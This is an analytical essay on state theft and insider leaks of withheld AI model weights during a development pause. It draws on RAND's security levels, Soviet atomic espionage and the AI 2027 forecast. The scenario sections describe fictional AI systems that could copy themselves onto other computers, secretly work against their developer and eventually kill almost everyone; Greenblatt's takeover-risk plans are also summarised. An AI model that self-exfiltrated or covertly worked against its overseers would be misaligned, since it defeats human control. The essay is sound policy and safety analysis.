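# Withheld AI models as targets: state theft and insider leaks during a pause

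## What a pause protects and what it exposes

A withheld model is a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer does not release, whether or not the developer's own staff still use it. Developers withhold models when they judge them dangerous in the wrong hands or do not yet trust their behaviour. Withholding a model is one form of pause, a deliberate halt to releasing, using or training models. A pause gives the developer time for testing and repairs, but it can also leave the developer storing a model that no rival can match, and whose files a thief could copy, for months or years. If a thief succeeds, the developer has given up the benefits of its own model while somebody else runs it without the caution that led to the pause.

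### What the weights are worth

Those files contain the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that make up what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and sells only the model's answers, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. None of those controls apply to a copy of the weights that someone else runs. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that you can either deal with under a company's control or take home and use as you like. Weight theft means copying the weights out of the developer's custody, and the developer cannot recall a copy.

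*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024) based on interviews with 32 experts, explains that attackers would target the weights first because they hold the results of the computing power, data and long series of improvements in method that go into training a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its day). Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a letter to nine AI companies, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley contrasted the theft of weights with older kinds of espionage, saying it is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing the finished product (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks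 Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*).

Running a trained model is cheap compared with training it. RAND put the cost of running one in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process (about four to every three words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A copy is therefore worth nearly what the training cost, at least to someone who would otherwise have had to train the model.

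A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best models with public weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that stolen weights erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That looks high for an ordinary frontier model. It is more plausible for a withheld model with an unusually long lead, measured as the time a rival would need to reach the same capability by its own work.

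A thief who has a model's weights still needs its architecture, the arrangement of parts into which the weights fit, and enough computing power to run it. RAND thought the architecture was a weak obstacle, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Recent models do much better on hard problems when they can use more computation on intermediate steps before answering, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so a thief with few chips gets fewer or worse answers from the same weights.

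The thief also lacks the people who built the model and any improvements they make later. A growing share of progress comes from work on models after their initial training, and a thief without capable researchers cannot do that work himself. Stolen weights normally become outdated as the developer moves on to better models. If the developer has stopped training, the weights become outdated only as fast as the thief's other rivals advance, so the developer can no longer count on making the stolen model obsolete.

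Outsiders can exploit a model without stealing its weights, though they gain less. They can get use of the model itself, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fortune (2026). They can also train their own model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reported that OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation but confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. A developer can cut off both kinds of access once it notices them, but it cannot cut off access to stolen weights.

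### Four things called a pause

RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public access through an API, and installation on another organisation's machines. People use "pause" to mean halting quite different activities on this list.

Withholding release improves security by closing the two settings that involve outsiders. Distillation requires a model's answers, which outsiders can't get from a model that serves no customers. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and a developer with no customers to serve is free to disconnect its model. But withholding release doesn't by itself disconnect the model. The weights may sit on the same servers as before, while researchers modify the model and staff use it every day. Contractors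 and partner firms may also have access.

When a developer stops internal use, employees no longer run the model for their own work. Fewer people and programs then access the weights, and a stolen staff password gives access to less. But unless the developer also moves the files, they remain on a network whose administrators can reach them. If the pause is meant for testing, researchers may well keep running the model too.

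Stopping training prevents the creation of new weights but leaves finished models in place, and they may still be on sale. A developer that halts a training run halfway also has partly trained versions on disk, which a thief with enough chips could finish training. A developer that never starts the run has no new weights to lose, but it still has its plans and methods. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is small and many people need to know it.

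When nobody runs a shelved model, the developer can store its weights offline, which removes most attacks over a network. Attackers can still target the building, its guards, the people with keys and any forgotten copy. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes that defeat otherwise thorough protection. Shelving also prevents anyone from studying the model or using it to build defences.

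A developer can combine these halts. Someone who hears only that a company "has paused" therefore knows little about what a thief could reach. They would also need to know which activities stopped and where the files went.

### The danger as three claims

The case that a pause invites theft rests on three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One claim is that a withheld model draws more attackers. Bengio and colleagues already describe closed weights as attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, and Banks and Grassley told the companies to expect highly motivated Chinese hackers, but neither was writing about pauses. Supporting the claim would require evidence that withholding a model, or announcing why, changed what attackers did. A model whose existence stays secret could even attract fewer attackers, since releasing it would show every customer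 what it can do.

Some also argue that a pause gives some insiders a motive to leak. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and partners' staff. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but the study describes traditional recruitment routes, namely bribery, extortion and planting a candidate among job applicants. The argument about pauses instead concerns someone who would never have sold a secret but comes to believe that withholding the model is wrong. A pause could also calm employees who might have leaked out of alarm at a hasty release, so its net effect on leaks is an open question.

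A longer pause gives spies and leakers more time, and RAND notes that many attempts make it more likely that one succeeds. But developers can use the same time to improve their security. RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, while the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take five years. A longer pause therefore helps thieves on balance only if security improves too slowly.

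### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The protection a model needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level against each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1): hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
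| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2): skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access through restricted software, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
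| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than that of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3 in late 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

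RAND's classes describe operations, and the same intelligence service can mount operations of more than one class. OC4 covers operations that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year. OC5 covers the handful that the most capable states prioritise. If a pause persuades a government that one company holds something exceptional, the company may face an OC5 operation from an adversary against which it had planned only for OC4.

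RAND also identified 38 methods that could contribute to stealing weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and asked its experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the layers of software on which a model runs, while the most sophisticated state would have more than an 80 percent chance (RAND 2024, press release).

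These figures are a rough centre of expert opinion on how likely a single operation is to complete one useful step against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They are not the odds of a complete theft. If a theft took four such steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance, it would succeed about 41 percent of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds, and five independent attempts at 20 percent each give about a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The experts also agreed far less about states than about amateurs. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

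### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In its notes, RAND cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The two counts presumably differ because Bengio and colleagues mention theft and leakage as separate routes.

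Little in the public record of 2026 changes this. In April, Banks and Grassley cited one espionage case, the conviction of a former Google employee for stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. They asked the nine companies how many people could access the weights, whether the companies believed they could protect the weights from Chinese attackers, and whether they would report a theft to the government.

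On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights are known, which is a looser claim than "none confirmed". Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered her request for comment, and her story reports no new cases. In December Free Press Journal still described weight theft as something that hackers could do.

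A model can be stolen without its developer noticing, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has obtained a model also has good reason to keep the theft secret, if only to protect access it might use again.

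A leading developer can also know of a breach and not disclose it publicly. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its employees and board in April but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual. There is no suggestion that the hacker reached any model weights.

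How much a lack of reported thefts should lower suspicion depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent suspicion that some state has copied a particular model. Hearing nothing would lower that to about 18 percent if one such theft in ten became public, and to about 2 percent if nine in ten did. Nobody knows the actual rate. File size helps the defender somewhat, since frontier weights run to terabytes and RAND expects large transfers to be easier to monitor. But both of the leaks that RAND counted became public because the models were circulating outside their developers' control, and a state that copied a withheld model for its own use would not need to circulate it.

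## The wartime atomic bomb project: secrecy noticed, secrets passed on

Archives and memoirs show how the Soviet Union learned about the American atomic bomb and roughly how much it gained, while no archive can yet show whether a state has copied an AI model. A Soviet physicist noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing. Scientists inside the project then passed its secrets to Moscow for political reasons.

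### How physicists stopped publishing

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Soon after German chemists split uranium in December 1938, physicists asked whether each split would release enough new neutrons to cause further splits. If so, the resulting chain reaction could power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share results on this question only among themselves. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard persuaded colleagues at Columbia University to delay their papers in March 1939, and several leading British and American physicists agreed to cooperate.

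Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join because they doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. They had also read a news release that wrongly suggested a Washington laboratory had beaten them to their discovery. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons each fission releases, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published too.

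According to Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, publication continued for about another year, though a few authors held papers back. In February 1940 Szilard (1940) asked the editor of the *Physical Review* to hold one of his manuscripts until Szilard released it by telegram. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb. That June, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American journals published on the subject.

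This secrecy probably did a lot of good. Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the measurement secret but eventually agreed to. German scientists got the measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

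### What Flyorov noticed

The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research when Germany invaded in June 1941. Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, wanted the research to resume. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. The physicist Rudolf Peierls told this story in his review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (The New York Review of Books, 1995).

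The Americans had not concealed that they were withholding research. A wartime item in TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to judge what the missing papers would have been about.

Flyorov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would later lead the Soviet project, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Kurchatov did not reply, so in April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin. On 28 September Stalin signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible.

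Peierls thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter to Stalin about the missing papers would have made any difference on its own. Soviet intelligence already had a copy of the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov's letter, and nobody acted on it. Holloway offers two reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report.

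Historians differ over what finally moved Stalin to act. Holloway mentions intelligence about German work that arrived by a separate route. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret reports on the British and American efforts, while an archival note from the Wilson Center credits both intelligence and pressure from Soviet scientists. Flyorov's letter was therefore probably one push among several. An earlier appeal, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), had urged the military in February 1941 to pursue atomic energy. It drew largely on papers published abroad, whereas Flyorov had noticed that papers were missing.

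The project that Stalin approved in 1942 also stayed small. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin turned the work into a crash programme, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the American project for years before Hiroshima, so seeing that the bomb worked evidently affected Stalin far more than knowing that the Americans were secretly building one.

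### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born refugee from Hitler, came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as part of a British team. His most useful early information concerned plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Plutonium nuclei split spontaneously so often that a plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. Soviet physicists could not have measured how often the nuclei split, because they had no plutonium at the time.

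In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In September he told his courier, Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing plutonium and uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. When Fuchs confessed to British investigators in January 1950, he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that Fuchs passed on more about American work on the hydrogen bomb than he admitted in his confession.

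Theodore Hall was a Harvard student when the project hired him at 18. According to Bunk's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, he reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and began to worry that summer, as the German army retreated, that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. Late that year he gave his former roommate, Saville Sax, a written description of implosion, which Sax took to a Soviet officer in New York, according to Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book *Bombshell*. The book concludes that Hall revealed implosion to the Soviets before Fuchs did.

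In a 1997 statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall said he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He did not admit to any specific act of espionage, but he described planning "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" simply to reveal that the project existed.

If that was the plan, it went badly wrong, because Moscow already knew about the project and Hall ended up handing over one of its central ideas. His statement, made half a century later, could be self-serving, but his wife remembered a similar explanation from 1947. In her account, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, he feared that the United States would become "very reactionary" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else.

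Neither man's explanation involves bribery or the other recruitment routes that RAND described. Neither objected to delay, though a developer's staff might during a pause. Hall objected to one country having sole control of the weapon. A developer that withholds its best model could face that objection too, even from employees who think the model is dangerous.

The United States was slow to discover both men. Investigators identified Fuchs only in August 1949, with the help of Soviet messages from 1944 that American codebreakers had recovered (Armed Forces Security Agency [AFSA], 1950). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that month. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

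### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb programme range from about one year to about three. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, put it at about a year. A joint committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that four spies had together advanced the programme by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American bomb, which implies that spying saved two to three years.

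Some of the people making these judgements had a stake in the answer. Kovalchuk and her colleagues work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, and Holloway describes a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit. The congressional committee wrote after a spy scandal, when Americans knew little about the Soviet programme. According to TIME's *Worse Than Murder*, it called Fuchs the most damaging spy "in the history of nations".

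The history of Soviet uranium enrichment provides a check on the higher estimates. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium weapon, which does not need implosion, if highly enriched uranium had been available in time. Soviet plants produced none until 1951. Without knowing about implosion, the Soviet Union might therefore have tested a uranium bomb around then, about two years after its actual plutonium test. This is only approximate, because espionage may have helped with enrichment too.

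Espionage did not save more time because a lack of information rarely held the project up. In a September 1944 letter to Beria, Kurchatov said he had been studying some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, but he called the state of Soviet work "completely unsatisfactory", especially in raw materials and uranium separation. A single find of 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved him a year in building his first experimental reactor, as much time as Kovalchuk and her colleagues credit to espionage for the whole bomb. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947, but his team finished two years late even with a detailed description of the American design.

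Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb's design, could not be certain that Fuchs's description was reliable, so his group verified everything. Stolen ideas about the hydrogen bomb helped interest Soviet scientists in a design that had no future, and they did not abandon it until early 1954. Peierls notes that the Soviet project also benefited from Smyth's account, which the American government published.

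### How far the comparison holds for model weights

The largest difference is what the thief receives. Fuchs delivered a description of the bomb, and the Soviet Union then spent four years building the industry to make one. Stolen weights are a finished product. Adding the time espionage saved to the four years the Soviets took gives an estimated American lead of five to seven years in July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb. Espionage removed between about 20 and 40 percent of that lead. A thief who already owned enough chips and needed two months to get a stolen model running would remove more than 90 percent of a two-year lead.

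Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, which the United States tried to keep from the Soviet Union. American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to join the Soviet occupation zone. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year the Soviets found large deposits in eastern Germany. Restrictions on chips could similarly delay a thief, but restrictions loose enough to allow widespread use of AI would probably also let a thief run a stolen model.

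Stolen weights are also easier to verify than stolen documents, because a thief can run the copied model and see what it does. Beria's fear of planted documents helped keep the MAUD report unused for months.

Hall could write the principle of implosion on a piece of paper, but nobody can memorize terabytes of model weights, so limits on outgoing data could stop an insider like him. However, the Soviets needed many deliveries over several years, so catching Fuchs early in 1945 would still have prevented him from delivering the full description that June. Catching a thief achieves much less once he has taken a complete copy of a model.

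The silence of 1940 was informative because physicists had published freely until then. An AI company that has always kept its methods to itself would give less away by publishing nothing, but one that releases models on a regular schedule might attract attention by missing a release. Even then, the Soviet case suggests that a government would want confirmation from spies or a public demonstration before committing major resources.

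The American project also did not pause. While Soviet engineers copied the 1945 bomb, American engineers were designing better ones, so the Soviet Union was still behind when it tested its copy in 1949. If a developer had paused training, a thief could catch up with it even after taking four years to exploit the stolen model, as the Soviets did with the bomb.

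## Scenarios in which theft ends a slowdown

A developer that pauses training gradually loses its lead, because its best model stays the same while rivals improve theirs. If a rival steals that model, the rest of the lead disappears at once. No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, so the concern rests on arithmetic about leads and on forecasters' scenarios.

### A lead of nine months

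Suppose a leader is nine months ahead of its closest rival and stops training for six months to study its best model. If nobody steals anything, the rival makes up six of the nine months and the leader resumes three months ahead.

Now suppose the rival copies the weights at the end of month two, when it is still seven months behind. The theft closes that gap at once. The leader has four months of its pause left, and a rival with the same skill and computing power can use them to build a better model, so the leader resumes four months behind.

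| Leader's position after six months | No theft | Weights stolen at the end of month two |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps training | Nine months ahead | Level |
| Leader stops training | Three months ahead | Four months behind |

Pausing sets the leader back six months without a theft and four months with one. Theft therefore doesn't increase the setback from pausing, but it leaves the leader behind a rival that never paused. The thief gains whatever lead remains on the day of the theft, which would be nine months at the start of the pause and three at the end.

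A leader that discovered the theft immediately could resume training and stay level with the thief, but it would have to end its pause a third of the way through. If it didn't notice the theft, it would continue pausing and fall further behind each month.

Few rivals have the leader's chips and staff, though. Suppose this one works at half the leader's pace and needs two months to get the stolen model running. It then has two months to work before the leader resumes, and makes as much progress as the leader would in one. After resuming, the leader could catch up in two months. If the rival needed four months to get started, it would only have the same model as the leader when the leader resumed, and with fewer chips it would get less research out of it.

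### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast told as a month-by-month fictional story that includes a theft. It is not evidence that a theft will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they warn that their guesses become much less certain after 2026, and the theft takes place in February 2027.

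The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. By then, OpenBrain has reached security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, the top of the range reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since the company would notice and tighten its security. So China's leaders must choose between stealing the current model now and waiting for a better one that may be better guarded. If OpenBrain had paused training, China's leaders would have had much less reason to wait.

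In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto other computers and survive there. OpenBrain withholds it from release but keeps training it and using it for research. The company briefs the government, which adds security requirements to a defence contract.

The requirements come too late to prevent a theft in February, when China steals the weights in under two hours by combining hacking with an insider's access. The scenario does not specify whether the insider is willing, coerced or unaware. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices the transfer, and the White House soon knows who was responsible. It sends military and intelligence staff to help protect OpenBrain and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. The cyberattacks do little damage because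 China has already disconnected its main data centre from outside networks.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. It advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent.

The nine-month example changes if the stolen model is like Agent-2, because the thief can use it to speed up its own research. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a model that tripled algorithmic progress would roughly double overall progress. A rival that would otherwise work at half the leader's pace would then match that pace. If the rival could start at once, it would again be four months ahead when the pause ended. This assumes that the leader has stopped using the model for its own research, as it might if it distrusted the model.

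### How the theft bears on the choice to slow down

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Executives reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives then hears much the same argument.

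AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

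OpenBrain recovers because it has more chips. During the slowdown, the President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five trailing American companies, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead again. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, also slow DeepCent down.

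The story has no version in which the theft fails, so it can't show directly how much the theft mattered, but it gives enough detail for a rough estimate. In January 2028 OpenBrain's new model is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so slowing down set OpenBrain back around three months. That is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead, but half the six-month lead it had in mid-2026. If DeepCent had still been six months behind, OpenBrain could have slowed down and stayed in front.

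The theft is probably not the only cause of the smaller lead. China also pools its companies' researchers and chips, and a remaining spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4. Research also moves much faster in late 2027 than in 2026, so DeepCent may be further behind in capability even though it is fewer months behind. The decision to pause, however, depends on the gap in time.

A leading developer's advantage may be small even without theft. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors, each only one month behind. If OpenBrain stopped for six weeks, it would lose first place even if its security were perfect.

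### Security that arrives after the theft

Theft could prevent a slowdown from starting. In one scenario, a laboratory builds a model for commercial reasons and finds that it makes AI research ten times faster. Its security is weak, and China copies the model immediately. The US government then takes charge of the laboratory's security, and nobody steals its later models. But China's research has already sped up, so the United States races towards systems much smarter than people to stay ahead. If the same security had been in place before the theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position, and could have gone more slowly.

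The leader might race even if it was likely to win comfortably. Suppose it needs eight months to build a decisively better system, and a thief with a fifth of its computing power needs 40. The leader could then spend two years on safety work and still finish first. But if it can't rule out that the thief will work four times faster than expected, it has to plan for a rival that finishes in ten months, which leaves only two months to spare. Both sides would be estimating how quickly AI can improve itself with little experience to go on.

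Theft could arguably calm a race. A government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst and speed up. If each side held a copy of the other's best model, each would know what the other had. Neither would gain much by rushing ahead, since the other would soon have the result.

The weakness in this argument is that a stolen model is useful as well as informative. Counting a rival's missiles doesn't add any to your own arsenal, but a copy of its best model can help you build a better one. Governments could get some of the same reassurance from inspections or from limited account access to each other's models, though it would be hard to confirm that the model on offer was the best one and was running at full strength.

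### Greenblatt's plans and the time each provides

The damage a theft would do depends partly on where the time for a slowdown comes from. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they require. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies only on the leading company's lead, which Greenblatt puts at two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support, and in Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort.

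Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which are among the plans with the least time for a theft to take away.

Plan C depends most directly on security that already works. The company can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and the nine-month example is the best case in Greenblatt's range. If the lead is two months, one theft in the first week could eliminate it. The company also couldn't build the missing defences during the pause, since even RAND's urgent recommendations would take about a year to implement.

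Plan B needs protection against foreign intelligence services for as long as the government wants to preserve the gap. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the United States gains time by sabotaging its rivals in the version described in *AI 2040*, the same forecasters' follow-up from the AI Futures Project. Sabotage can slow a rival's training, but it does less against a rival that has stolen a finished model, unless it also stops that rival from running the model. Sabotage also gives the country under attack more reason to try to steal one.

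Under Plan A, the extra time comes from an agreement, so secrecy matters less. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. thezvi describes a deal in which the two countries share their research, audit all data centres and jointly control the supply of chips. Much of what a spy would want is then already available, and inspectors can watch the large data centres needed to run a stolen model at scale. Greenblatt calls verification and very strong transparency the core of the plan.

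Plan A still needs some security. A country outside the agreement could steal a model, and so could a criminal group that needed only enough computing power for one attack. The agreement might also collapse, leaving each side with whatever it had copied in the meantime.

### Weak security as a reason to pause

Poor security might bring about a useful pause. A developer that knows it can't protect its next model has a reason not to build it yet. A government that found out how exposed a developer was might order it to stop until its defences were ready. If so, failing to prepare in advance would do less harm than it seems, because work on the model would stop while the developer built those defences.

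The work might not stop, because a developer that fears its competitors may keep training while it improves its security. OpenBrain does this in *AI 2027*, where officials add requirements to a contract and research continues. Developers are most tempted to continue when they expect decisive advances within a year or two, because a long halt for security would use up most of that time.

Such a pause might also come too early. Time for safety research is probably more useful once a developer has a model that can do much of that research. A halt forced by weak defences would tend to come before then and use up lead that the developer needs later. In the example of a nine-month lead, a developer that stopped for four months to build defences and then for six to study its model would resume one month behind, even if nobody stole anything.

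That is still better than resuming four months behind after a theft. For a leader that cared only about its average position at the end, a security halt that completely removed the danger would be worthwhile if the chance of a theft in month two were above four in seven, or about 57 percent. A leader that cared more about not falling far behind than about being slightly ahead would accept the delay at a lower chance of theft.

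## Claude Mythos Preview and why a withheld model attracts theft

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. A small group of outsiders gained access to it the same day. The model is a real case for testing the claim that withholding a model attracts attackers. The pause covered only general release. Employees and partner organisations still used the model, and the company had a successor ready by June.

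### What Anthropic withheld and who got it

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, which it had never done before, according to its report on the model's tests (the system card). The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that attackers would benefit from this skill if anyone could buy access. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model.

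News of the model got out early, when Fortune first reported its existence after a security lapse left details in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. By then the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system with a reputation for security.

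Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so it was giving defenders a head start of unknown length.

### How a group of enthusiasts got in

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and describes the forum as a place for gathering intelligence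 on unreleased AI models.

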